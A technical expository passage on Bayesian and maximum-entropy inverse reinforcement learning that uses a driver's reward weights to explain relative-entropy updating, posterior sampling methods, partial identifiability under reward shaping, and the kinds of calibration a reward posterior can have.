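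Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, draw the same kind of distinction using a factory that makes loaded dice. On average across the factory, a two comes up twice as often as a five. Someone who buys one die should use this average to form a prior, then let the tosses of that die override it. An engineer describing the factory's whole output should keep the average as a constraint alongside the data. Giffin and Caticha think it is correct that the two procedures give different distributions, because the buyer and the engineer have different information.

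Using a fleet average only as a prior gives a very different result from imposing it as a constraint on beliefs about one driver. Suppose the fleet averages 60% fast trips, and the learner is given this average and then observes one driver take 60 fast trips in 100. If the learner uses the average only as a prior, its distribution over reward functions becomes (0.212, 0.788, 0.000) and keeps narrowing as it observes more trips. If its beliefs about this driver must always predict 60%, the distribution becomes (0.433, 0.567, 0.000) and further trips don't change it.

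### Judy Benjamin

Critics of relative-entropy updating have concentrated on cases where information does not come as a record of events. The best known is in Van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981). Private Judy Benjamin is lost in territory divided into a Blue half and a Red half, each with a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She then learns by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its Headquarters area.

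Relative entropy raises the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 0.533, although most people judge that the message has no bearing on whether Judy is in Blue or Red territory. To satisfy the message, she has to change her beliefs within the Red half, which adds to the relative entropy in proportion to the probability of being there. Moving some probability to Blue reduces the total. The probability of Blue rises in this way for any odds other than even ones. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, ask what Judy should do if she knows in advance that a message with uneven odds is coming. Every such message would raise the probability of Blue, so it seems she should raise it before the message arrives.

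The three-weight learner has the same problem. Suppose it learns only that, if the driver cares about speed at all, the odds are 3 to 1 that he prefers to go fast. Relative-entropy updating raises the probability that he does not care about speed from 0.333 to 0.363, although the learner has received no evidence of indifference.

One reply, which Van Fraassen credited to Peter Williams, concerns the limiting case where the message makes the Red Headquarters area certain given Red. Such a message would tell Judy that she is not in the Red Second Company area, and both ordinary conditioning and relative entropy would then put Blue at 2/3. A rule that left Blue at 1/2 for all other odds would have to jump here. According to Grove and Halpern, Van Fraassen found this decisive against the intuitive answer of 1/2 and later endorsed relative entropy along with a family of similar rules. Lukits (2014),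 in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, also defends the entropy answer, arguing that its opponents misapply independence assumptions and that an intuitive treatment of the case supports it.

Another way to get the intuitive answer is to change the measure of distance. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn construct a distance function that yields Adams conditioning, which changes the probabilities within Red but not the probability of Red itself. The reversed relative entropy D(q‖p) also keeps Blue at 1/2 in this example. But Caticha and Giffin's argument excludes this measure, so anyone who finds the intuitive answer compelling has a reason to doubt one of their premises.

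Grove and Halpern keep ordinary conditioning but apply it to a larger space, treating the message as a fact about what headquarters believes. Judy starts with a uniform distribution over all the ways headquarters might divide its probability among the four areas, keeps those that fit the message, and averages them. Under this prior, headquarters' probability for Blue is independent of how it divides the Red half, so Blue stays at 1/2 whatever the odds. The limiting case no longer counts against this answer, because learning that headquarters is nearly certain of something is different from learning that it is true. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that the result depends on their assumptions about which messages headquarters could have sent, and that "uniform" has no unique meaning for continuous quantities.

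Their answer seems better for a learner, since it requires the designer to state where the information came from. It is also much harder to automate, because someone has to build the larger space by hand, whereas a program can apply relative-entropy updating to any constraint.

### Updating in too small a space

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, examine when the larger space is unnecessary. They start with the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. In the space of three car positions, conditioning on "not behind that door" gives the two closed doors equal probability. In a space that also contains the host's possible choices, the closed door the contestant didn't pick has probability 2/3, assuming the host always reveals a goat and chooses at random when he has two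 to choose from. Conditioning in the small space is safe only if the report is equally probable in every situation compatible with it, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random.

A reward learner can violate this condition through careless record-keeping. Suppose the driver is indifferent to speed (θ = 0), but the recording device loses half of the slow trips. About two thirds of the surviving records are then fast. A learner that receives 67 fast trips out of 100 and ignores the losses gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.993. A learner that also applies Bayes' rule, but on a space that includes the losses, gives θ = 0 a probability above 0.999.

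The results are worse for relative entropy. Grünwald and Halpern consider a setting with two possible reports, each of which assigns probabilities to two overlapping events. Unless both reports reduce to Jeffrey's rule, relative-entropy updating in the small space must disagree with conditioning in the large space for at least one of them. Reports that reduce to Jeffrey's rule have measure zero among all possible reports.

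Grünwald and Halpern also concede that relative-entropy updating does well in many applications. When the information is the observed average of many independent outcomes, the update comes close to conditioning in the larger space. This result supports the path distribution as a description of behaviour, and it explains why the fleet of drivers leads to (0.574, 0.285, 0.141). It does not apply to the weights of one driver, because that driver's trips all depend on the same unknown θ and so are not independent from the learner's point of view.

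Grove and Halpern's solution to the Judy Benjamin problem is harder to apply to omitted features. They could repair the space because they knew that headquarters' beliefs were missing from it, but the designer who left the school out of the driver's reward function does not know what to add. Grünwald and Halpern observe that it may become clear only after the fact that a larger space is needed and what form it must take.

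Relative-entropy updating is no better than Bayes' rule at recovering a reward function that has zero prior probability, because any distribution that gives it positive probability has infinite relative entropy with respect to the prior. Caticha calls a zero prior a tremendously serious commitment and recommends a very low probability as the safer choice. This works only for possibilities that the designer has thought of but considers unlikely.

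In the three-weight example, a driver who goes fast 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.405, which is not on the learner's list. As the trips accumulate, the Bayesian posterior settles on θ = 0 and its forecast approaches 50%. The distribution that constrains the average over θ continues to forecast 60% and stays wide, but the missing weight does not cause this width. If a driver's weight were 0, the observed share of fast trips would be 50%, which the uniform prior already predicts, so constraining the average would still leave each weight with a probability of one third after a million trips. A machine that relied on this width to decide when to be cautious would therefore be cautious even about drivers whom its reward functions describe perfectly.

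### Sampling reward functions

In practice, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies Bayes' rule to a space of reward functions too large to list. Ramachandran and Amir gave each of the N states its own reward, so their program had to explore an N-dimensional space. They used entropy mainly in the prior, citing the maximum-entropy principle to justify independent rewards when nothing else is known. They then chose a uniform or Gaussian distribution, a Laplace distribution if most states probably have negligible reward, or a beta distribution if a few goal states stand out. They also proved that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior.

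Their sampler, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, meaning it moves through the space so that the time it spends in each region is proportional to the posterior probability there.

1. Start from a random reward function on a grid and compute the optimal policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the neighbour. If it is not, improve the policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the two reward functions are so similar.
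4. Move to the neighbour if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat from the second step, and average the reward functions visited to estimate the posterior mean.

Step 3 saves most of the work, since solving the whole planning problem afresh for every candidate would be very slow.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the chain gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps that grows as N² log(1/ε). The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. With a fixed rationality coefficient, this changes the posterior because smaller rewards describe a more careless expert, though Ramachandran and Amir regard the requirement as harmless because the average reward function can be scaled back up afterwards. The requirement also means that the log likelihood in the proof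 varies by at most a constant over the whole space, so the guarantee covers only posteriors that differ moderately from the prior. The published posterior also mistakenly treats the likelihood's normalising factor as a constant, although it depends on the reward function. Without this factor, raising every reward by the same amount would make the same demonstrations appear more probable. Bajgar and colleagues write the factor out in full.

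In experiments on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. One of their simulated experts had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior on a 16-state problem by comparing its samples with generated reward functions that had led the expert to the same trajectory. The two sets of points looked alike on a scatter plot, but they were compared only by eye.

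### Combining the posterior with the path likelihood

Nothing in Bayes' rule requires Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action likelihood. The learner can use the maximum-entropy path formula instead and treat its weights as unknown. After n demonstrations with average features μ̂, the log posterior is

log q(θ) + n(θ·μ̂ − log Z(θ)) + constant.

The expression in brackets is the log likelihood that maximum-entropy fitting maximises. It has a single peak, so the posterior does too if the prior is Gaussian or flat, whereas Ramachandran and Amir describe their posterior as typically having several peaks.

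The posterior now depends explicitly on the number of demonstrations, n. If the prior is nearly flat, the curvature of the log posterior near its peak is n times the variance of the features under the model. For one feature, the standard deviation of the posterior is therefore about 1/√(n × variance). The variance of f is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so for the two learners who reached the same weight of 1.10, the standard deviation is about 1.15 after 4 trips (a rough figure for so small a sample) and 0.07 after 1,000.

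Sampling takes more computation than a maximum-entropy fit. The fit follows the gradient to a single estimate, whereas a sampler has to recompute Z(θ) for nearly every candidate θ, which means solving the planning problem again each time.

### Scaling up

Most later work has tried to avoid this repeated planning. Bajgar and colleagues recount the main steps. Michini and How (2012) restricted the calculation to the most relevant states and actions. Mandyam and colleagues (2023) solved the planning problem for a fixed set of reward functions and interpolated between the results, which still worked only for very small problems. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and others published in 2024, samples the values of actions instead of the rewards. If Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent can expect after taking action a in state s, the reward follows in one step:

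R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)].

Computing values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. ValueWalk is still a sampler, however, and becomes slow when there are many dimensions.

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation, adjusting the parameters of a convenient family of distributions, usually Gaussian, to minimise the expected negative log likelihood plus the relative entropy to the prior. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) first applied this to reward functions, with a method called AVRIL. It represents a distribution over rewards but ties it to a single estimate of the action values, and hence to a single policy. According to Bajgar and colleagues, this removes much of the uncertainty in the true posterior. The result also depends heavily on a parameter that sets the strength of the tie. The distribution falls back to the prior if the tie is too weak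 and collapses towards a point if it is too strong.

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2026, puts the Gaussian distribution on the action values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation, and a list of numbers from which the program computes correlations. The equation above then yields a distribution over rewards. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so the program approximates it by taking the maximum of two at a time, a technique Charles Clark published in 1961. QVIRL was tested on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, learning from raw pixels and 20 expert demonstrations. It scored 19.7 and 701, while the strongest method without a posterior scored 20.0 and 740.

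QVIRL's objective differs slightly from the one that defines the Bayesian posterior. For each recorded action, it takes the logarithm of the action's average probability under the current distribution, whereas Bayes' rule requires the average of the logarithm. This matters when the learner sees the same choice many times. For the driver with 60 fast trips in 100, QVIRL's form of the objective gives (0.556, 0.291, 0.153). With more trips at the same rate, the distribution approaches (0.574, 0.285, 0.141), the answer obtained by constraining the average over θ, and stops narrowing. A distribution can satisfy this objective by predicting the right mixture of choices, even if no single reward function in it predicts that mixture.

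This difference probably has little effect in the gridworlds where Bajgar and colleagues checked their posteriors, since each had 64 states and the learner saw only five demonstrations of five steps. They ran the methods on 100 random gridworlds and measured how often a 90% interval for a state's reward contained the true value. The figures were 88.8% for ValueWalk, 90.1% for QVIRL and 52.1% for AVRIL. AVRIL's overconfidence also made it worse at selecting starting states for further demonstrations. It stopped improving after ten queries, while QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk. Each state had its own Gaussian reward, so the learner's space of reward functions always contained the true one.

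## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Even a learner with a complete feature list and unlimited demonstrations cannot always work out what a person values. Suppose the driver behaves exactly as the causal-entropy equations describe, and the learner watches for long enough to know π(a | s), the probability of each action in each state. The equations connect this policy to the reward through V(s), the value of being in state s. Rearranged, they read

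R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The learner knows the first term on the right but never observes V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function ν of the state can replace V, and that each ν gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. In a network with 100 junctions and three turns at each, a reward function consists of 300 numbers. The policy has only 200 independent values, because the three probabilities at each junction sum to one. The other 100 numbers are the values of ν, which the demonstrations do not determine.

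### Potential shaping

Changing ν amounts to adding a shaping potential, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path, each addition cancels part of the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the driver's choices cannot change.

For example, let Φ be 5 on the motorway and 0 everywhere else, with a discount factor of 0.9. Joining the motorway then adds 4.5 to the reward, each further step on it subtracts 0.5, and leaving it subtracts 5. On a trip that joins, stays on for two more steps and leaves, the discounted changes sum to 4.5 − 0.45 − 0.405 − 3.645 = 0. A driver who is rewarded for joining and penalised for staying on and leaving therefore behaves exactly like one whose reward has none of these changes.

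Demonstrations leave much less ambiguity about the reward when it is linear in a few features of the state, but some remains. With no chance events and no discounting, the path formula shows how much. Suppose d is a direction in weight space for which d·F(τ) has the same value c on every available path. Moving θ to θ + td adds tc to the reward of every path and also to log Z(θ), so every path keeps its probability, and the demonstrations contain no information about where θ lies along d.

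The two-route menu has such a direction. Suppose the designer had listed g, the school, alongside f. Both features are 1 on the same route and 0 on the other, so raising the weight on f and lowering the weight on g by the same amount leaves both routes' rewards unchanged. The learner can infer that the two weights sum to −1, but not that they are 1 and −2. With both features recorded, it could infer both weights on the four-route menu.

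Cao and colleagues mention a less obvious case, in which the states fall into groups that the person visits in strict rotation. For example, a delivery driver might always alternate between depots and customers. Adding 1 to the reward of every depot and subtracting 1/γ from that of every customer changes none of the driver's decisions, so we cannot tell from the records whether the driver enjoys depots.

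### Scale and carelessness

When the maximum-entropy model includes a separate rationality coefficient β, choices depend only on the product βθ, so the learner still cannot tell a strong preference from careful choice. Fixing β in advance gives a definite estimate of θ, but the size of that estimate depends on the chosen value of β.

This ambiguity is usually harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a wrong β in the maximum-causal-entropy model only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. It also proves that no other error in the behavioural model is certain to preserve the ranking. The scale matters when a machine compares the driver's reward with something in other units, such as a second passenger's reward or the penalty for interrupting the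 driver with a question.

### What the posterior does with the gap

A reward posterior can represent all of this without special treatment. Split the weights into a part u that affects the probability of the demonstrations and a part w that does not. Bayes' rule gives

p(u, w | data) ∝ q(u) q(w | u) × likelihood(u),

and dividing by the posterior for u leaves p(w | u, data) = q(w | u). However many demonstrations arrive, the distribution of w for a given u stays the same as in the prior. If the prior also treats u and w as independent, the posterior for w is simply the prior.

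Suppose that the learner's features include snow on the road, but it observes the driver only in summer, when no available route has snow. With a standard normal prior, the 95% interval for the snow weight is ±1.96 before the first trip and still ±1.96 after a million trips. If the learner instead computes a single estimate with the common penalty proportional to the squared weights, the estimate is exactly zero, because the likelihood does not depend on the snow weight and the penalty is smallest at zero. An estimate of zero implies that the driver does not mind snow, even though the trips provide no evidence either way.

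The estimate of zero is also the centre of the posterior, so the two learners differ only in the width that the second one discards. In winter, the choice is between a fast mountain pass with snow (reward 1 + θ_snow) and a slow valley road without it (reward 0). Both learners expect a reward of 1 from the pass, but the posterior gives a 16% probability that the driver would prefer the valley, P(θ_snow < −1) under a standard normal distribution. Ramachandran and Amir's result implies that a machine that only maximises expected reward takes the pass whichever learner it uses. A machine that asks before acting on a doubtful preference needs the width to tell that this preference is doubtful.

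The learner needs a record of the routes available to the driver as well as the routes taken, because it should draw different inferences from snowy routes that were unavailable and those that were merely unused. If the driver had been offered a snowy route and an otherwise identical clear one 50 times, and had taken the clear one every time, the likelihood would no longer be flat, and the posterior for the snow weight would peak at about −2.8.

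A prior that correlates the weights also lets the learner draw conclusions about snow without seeing any. Suppose the prior gives the weights on rain and snow a correlation of 0.8, and the demonstrations establish that the weight on rain is −1. The snow weight then has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so its interval runs from −1.98 to 0.38. This inference may be sensible, but it comes entirely from the assumed correlation.

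On the two-route menu, independent standard normal priors and a known sum of −1 give the school weight a mean of −0.5 and a 95% interval from −1.89 to 0.89. The true weight of −2 lies just outside this interval because the driver's weights, 1 and −2, are an unusual draw from the prior. More trips on the same two routes cannot correct the error. The penalised estimate is −0.5 for each feature. If a fast road that avoids the school later opened, a machine using this estimate would stay on the slow road, although the driver would much prefer the new one.

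### Priors that look neutral

A learner that falls back on its prior is still making an assumption about behavior, because a prior that is uniform over reward weights is not uniform over choice probabilities. Suppose a driver chooses between a fast and a slow route with weight θ on speed, and the designer makes θ uniform between −10 and 10. The probability of going fast lies between 10% and 90% only if θ is within 2.2 of zero, so this prior gives a 78% probability that the driver takes the same route more than nine times in ten. A standard normal prior gives only a 3% probability, so it assumes that drivers are rarely that consistent.

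Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, proved a general version of this for the uniform prior that Ramachandran and Amir had suggested. In some environments, two policies are optimal for different shares of the reward functions in the prior. This happens in the earlier example of three routes from A to B, where routes 1 and 2 share a road before it splits. If the rewards of the three routes are independent draws from the same distribution, each route is best with probability 1/3. A policy must also specify what the driver would do at the split, even if he never reaches it. "Take the splitting road, then route 1" is therefore optimal with probability 1/3, whereas "take route 3, but prefer route 1 at the split" is optimal with probability 1/6.

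Lazzati and Metelli regard such inequality as a bias and construct priors that remove it. They limit the value of each state and the advantage of each action over the driver's usual behaviour there, rather than the rewards, so that all deterministic policies have equal probability. In the three-route example, however, this would make route 3 the best route half the time, which is no easier to defend as neutral. Lazzati and Metelli also note that the equality may not hold in a different environment, and they use their priors for averaging, without assuming that people's rewards follow them.

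The list of features affects the prior too. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, ask for the probability that an object is colourful when nothing is known about it. Maximum entropy gives 1/2 if the language has one word, "colourful". If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means at least one of them, the answer is 7/8. They show that ordinary Bayesian conditioning from a uniform prior has the same problem.

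The same problem arises when features overlap. Suppose the designer lists both "snow on the road" and "winter surface", and the two features equal 1 on exactly the same roads. The driver's attitude to snow is then represented by the sum of two weights. If the weights have independent standard normal priors, their sum has a wider prior than either weight.

| Copies of the snow feature | Standard deviation of the total weight | 95% interval | Probability that the driver prefers the valley road |
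|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | ±1.96 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.41 | ±2.77 | 24% |
| 4 | 2.00 | ±3.92 | 31% |

No summer demonstration can undo this. If a machine asks whenever the probability exceeds 20%, whether it asks would therefore depend on an arbitrary detail of the feature list. Measuring a distance in miles instead of kilometres has a similar effect if the prior on the weight stays the same.

Halpern and Koller proved that an inference procedure that gives the same answers under every equivalent description, and ignores irrelevant information, can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows logically from its premises. A learner that draws substantial conclusions about what the demonstrations leave undetermined must therefore depend on how someone described the problem. As a compromise, they require the same answers only under changes of description that seem reasonable, such as a change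 of units. For reward learning, a designer could set the prior on differences in reward between specific routes, which people can judge, and derive the prior on the weights from that. Duplicating features or changing units would then not affect the prior on those differences.

### When the environment changes

The ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Skalse and Abate proved that any two reward functions with the same maximum-causal-entropy policy rank all policies in the same order there. The same holds for the action-by-action model of Ramachandran and Amir, but not for a perfectly optimal demonstrator, except in trivial environments. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour shows which action is best, but not how much worse the others are. When a demonstrator chooses imperfectly, the frequency of mistakes reveals how much worse the other actions are.

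The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose the learner has settled on the reward function with the extra 4.5 for joining the motorway, and roadworks then divert the slip road back to the junction where it starts. If the learner attached the bonus to the action of turning onto the slip road, a machine planning with this reward can take the turn repeatedly, for a total discounted reward of 45, without ever reaching the motorway and having the bonus cancelled. If the learner attached the shaping terms to the states before and after the move, a turn that leads back to the same junction earns no bonus. In the demonstrations, the turn always led to the motorway, so the learner could not tell from them which version was right.

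Skalse and Abate describe the difference between the two versions of the reward as a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. Behaviour stays the same as long as the action's expected reward does. Rewards for outcomes that never occurred can take any value. They prove that, because of this freedom, nothing about the optimal policy can be guaranteed once the outcome probabilities change. Potential shaping has the same consequence if the discount factor changes.

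They also measured how bad the result can be, using a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies identically and has a maximum of 1. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some pair of reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well is at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to it. The same is true for the discount factor unless the driver's actions don't affect where he ends up. In the motorway example, if the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.901, the extras on the four-step trip no longer cancel. They add up to −0.014 with a potential of 5, and to −13.6 with a potential of 5,000. A small change is enough because the demonstrations fit both potentials equally well and don't limit how large the potential may be.

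The theorem therefore describes what demonstrations can guarantee without a prior. A prior that makes a potential of 5,000 very improbable also makes such a large error improbable, so it would be reasonable to expect a small change in the discount factor to have a small effect. That confidence would come from the designer's assumptions about how large rewards can be. Restricting the reward to a few features of the state also excludes most potentials, including the motorway bonus if the only features are speed and snow. This restriction does not help determine the snow weight, which becomes relevant when it first snows.

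### Choosing from the feasible set

Researchers call the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli sort methods for using it into three groups. The first picks an arbitrary member, which may be wrong, the second minimises the largest loss that any member could produce, and the third averages over the members. Their 2025 paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, takes the second, worst-case approach and gives an algorithm for deciding which of two policies the demonstrator would prefer.

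Worst-case reasoning does not always lead to caution. Suppose the snow weight can be anywhere between −2 and 2, so that the pass is worth between −1 and 3 and the valley road is worth 0. Choosing the pass could give up at most 1 in reward relative to the valley road, but choosing the valley road could give up as much as 3 relative to the pass. A machine that minimises the most it could give up therefore takes the pass, while one that maximises its lowest possible reward takes the valley road.

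For averaging, Lazzati and Metelli found a simple formula. The average of the feasible set under their prior, which they call the centroid, is

R(s, a) = log π(a | s),

up to a change of scale and a constant, provided the demonstrator visits every state. This is Cao and colleagues' formula with ν set to zero. The prior limits the value of each state to a range that is symmetric around zero, so the values average out. A program can compute the centroid by counting actions, without solving a planning problem. The number of demonstrations needed for an error of at most ε grows in proportion to 1/ε², and is larger if the person takes some actions very rarely.

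In the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also best for the true reward, but in other environments it can be a poor one. Lazzati and Metelli tested centroids on a 10-by-10 grid with reversed controls, so that the action for "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies repeated the demonstrated actions as far as possible. If the demonstrator had been trying to reach a place, the same actions would now lead away from it.

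*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample bounds on the error of a related estimator, which recovers one member of the feasible set, chosen by least squares. Guarantees of this kind show that the estimate converges to the chosen member, but choosing the member this way only assumes that it is the person's own reward function.

The same applies to methods that prefer simple rewards. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider people whose preferences may change during a task, which makes the ambiguity worse because each time step has its own free function ν. They look for the reward function that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour, then starts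 a new interval. They proved that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. For cases where the features are unknown, they also use an approximation to look for the reward function that needs the fewest features. The first method suits people whose preferences rarely change. For a driver whose preferences change often, it could return the wrong reward history, one that has few changes but still fits the recorded behaviour.

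### Adding people and environments

New evidence can shrink the feasible set without a preference for simplicity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from several imperfect people who share a goal. Someone declares an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding a person can never enlarge the set.

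Kim and colleagues proved that the set shrinks if the new person spends enough time on actions nobody had shown before and has a low enough declared limit. For example, if all the rewards sum to one, the earlier demonstrators covered 20 state-action pairs, and the new person spends 10% of the time on other pairs, a limit below 0.005 is enough. With suitable coverage, the method can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. They also constructed cases in which a maximum-entropy estimator that sets each person's rationality coefficient from the declared limit keeps a constant error, while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

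These results depend on the limits being correct, since a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. The set also includes the reward function that gives every action the same reward, because no demonstrator is suboptimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need another rule for choosing a useful reward function from the set.

Watching the same person in a second environment can remove the shaping ambiguity, leaving the reward undetermined only up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that this works if the two environments have the same reward and their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. Each environment has its own unknown function ν, and the two resulting formulas for R must agree for every state and action. With 100 junctions and three turns at each, this gives 300 equations for 200 unknowns. If the environments are too similar, the equations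 can still be solved, but small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this kind of result to people whose choices follow smooth rules other than the exponential one. The result does not extend to someone who always takes the best action, or who does so except for occasional random choices, because we can't tell from that behaviour how close in value the alternatives were.

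The remaining problem is choosing which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method with guarantees for rewards that are linear in known features. The learner first cycles through a fixed list of environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has. Information is measured by the curvature of the log likelihood, which is zero in any direction of the weights that demonstrations in an environment cannot determine, such as the snow weight in summer.

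After the first phase, the largest loss across the listed environments falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are listed. In an experiment with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what simple cycling achieved with 100. This version often chose mazes that nobody could solve. When every goal is out of reach and the demonstrator wanders at random, the learner learns that the reachable squares are all worth the same.

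The advantage also carried over to environments outside the list. Villin and colleagues trained each method on ten environments, some much more closely related than others, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The largest loss was 0.126 for active choice without the first phase, 0.196 for cycling and 0.244 for staying in a single environment. When the ten training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, cycling did nearly as well as active choice (0.032 against 0.029), and staying in one environment did far worse (0.182).

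For new environments, the guarantee has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term covers the directions that none of the listed environments reveals, and it grows with the largest weights the learner considers possible. If every listed environment is a summer road network, the whole snow weight falls under this term. If one simulated road network with snow were added, the learner could estimate the snow weight like any other.

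## What it means for a reward posterior to be calibrated

A learner that has seen only summer trips gives the snow weight a 95% interval from −1.96 to 1.96, and more summer trips do not change it. How often the interval contains the true weight depends on whether the learner is tested on many drivers or repeatedly on one. Across many drivers whose snow weights follow the standard normal prior, the interval contains the true weight for 95% of them. If the learner instead starts over each time with new summer trips from the same driver, the interval always misses a snow weight of −2.5 and always contains a weight of −1.

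Both ways of counting are called calibration. A third kind of calibration concerns what the posterior implies about the driver's future routes, and a fourth concerns what it implies about which policies would be good for the driver.

### Four kinds of calibration

Prior-average coverage is what the snow interval has across many drivers. Suppose someone draws a reward function from the prior, lets the modelled person produce demonstrations, and computes a set C(x) that has a posterior probability of 0.95 given the record x. Over many repetitions, the set contains the drawn reward function 95% of the time. The proof takes one line:

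P(θ ∈ C(X)) = Σ q(x) P(θ ∈ C(x) | x) = Σ q(x) × 0.95 = 0.95.

The first step groups the repetitions by the record they produced. The second step uses the fact that the posterior is the conditional distribution of θ given x when θ is drawn from the prior and x from the model. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) states the same two conditions.

Fixed-reward coverage is how often the set contains the true reward function when that function is held fixed and only the demonstrations are repeated. The earlier learner with three possible weights (1, 0 and −1) shows how the two kinds of coverage differ. After one fast trip, the set {1, 0} has a posterior probability of 0.821, and after one slow trip, so does {0, −1}. The set always contains θ = 0. It contains θ = 1 only after a fast trip, which a driver with that weight makes 73.1% of the time, and coverage for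 θ = −1 is also 73.1%, by symmetry. Average coverage across the three drivers is 82.1%, as the proof implies, but coverage is higher than that for θ = 0 and lower for the other two.

The difference shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, if the model is right and the demonstrations carry information about the weight. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the reason. With many observations, the posterior is close to a normal distribution whose centre differs from the true weight by a random error, and the variance of that error equals the posterior variance. A 95% interval then contains the true weight in about 95% of repeated data sets, whatever the weight is. Summer trips carry no information about the snow weight, so adding more of them does not shrink the difference for that weight.

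Forecast calibration concerns predictions of behaviour. If a learner gives many trips a 70% probability of being fast, about 70% of them should be fast. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies this measure to language-model reward models, which predict which of two responses a person will prefer, and extends it to upper and lower bounds on those predictions. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a predictor that always returns the overall average gets an error of zero, which is the weakness that Grünwald's rain forecaster illustrated.

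Policy calibration concerns a machine's probabilities about how good a course of action is for a person. Suppose a machine assigns a probability of 90% to statements such as "this route is better for the driver than that one" across many people or tasks. The machine is calibrated in this sense if about 90% of those statements are true.

### Width and accuracy

A wide posterior can still be miscalibrated. Suppose the 95% interval for the snow weight runs from −1.96 to 1.96. In a mountain town where drivers' snow weights average −3 with a standard deviation of 1, that interval contains the weights of only 15% of drivers. If all drivers' weights were instead within 0.3 of zero, the interval would contain every one of them, and the posterior would still be miscalibrated because 95% would be too low.

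A program that ignored every demonstration and returned the prior would be useless, yet it would have exact prior-average coverage in any population that matched the prior. For this reason *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which estimates the parameters of network models, scores calibration separately from contraction (how concentrated the posterior becomes) and recovery (how closely the estimates follow the true values). An accurate estimate does not guarantee calibration. An estimate that is off by 0.1 is accurate enough for most purposes, but an interval of ±0.01 around it misses the true value.

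### When the true reward function is outside the set

When the driver's reward is f − 2g and the learner considers only θf, the proof of prior-average coverage still holds, but it applies to a population of drivers who care only about speed, which excludes this driver. Fixed-reward coverage requires the interval to contain the true θ, and no θ gives this driver's reward. One can substitute the best-fitting weight, which is 1 on the four-route menu, but covering that weight reliably would be a property of the learner's model and would not necessarily matter to the driver.

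A policy has a value to the driver even if the learner can't express it. Taking the fast road past the school gives the driver a reward of −1, and taking the slow road that avoids the school gives 0. Suppose the learner starts from a nearly flat prior and sees 73 fast trips in 100. Its posterior then gives a probability above 99.99% that θ is positive, and so that the fast road past the school is better for the driver. This conclusion is false because the fast road gives the driver a lower reward, which we can check without referring to θ.

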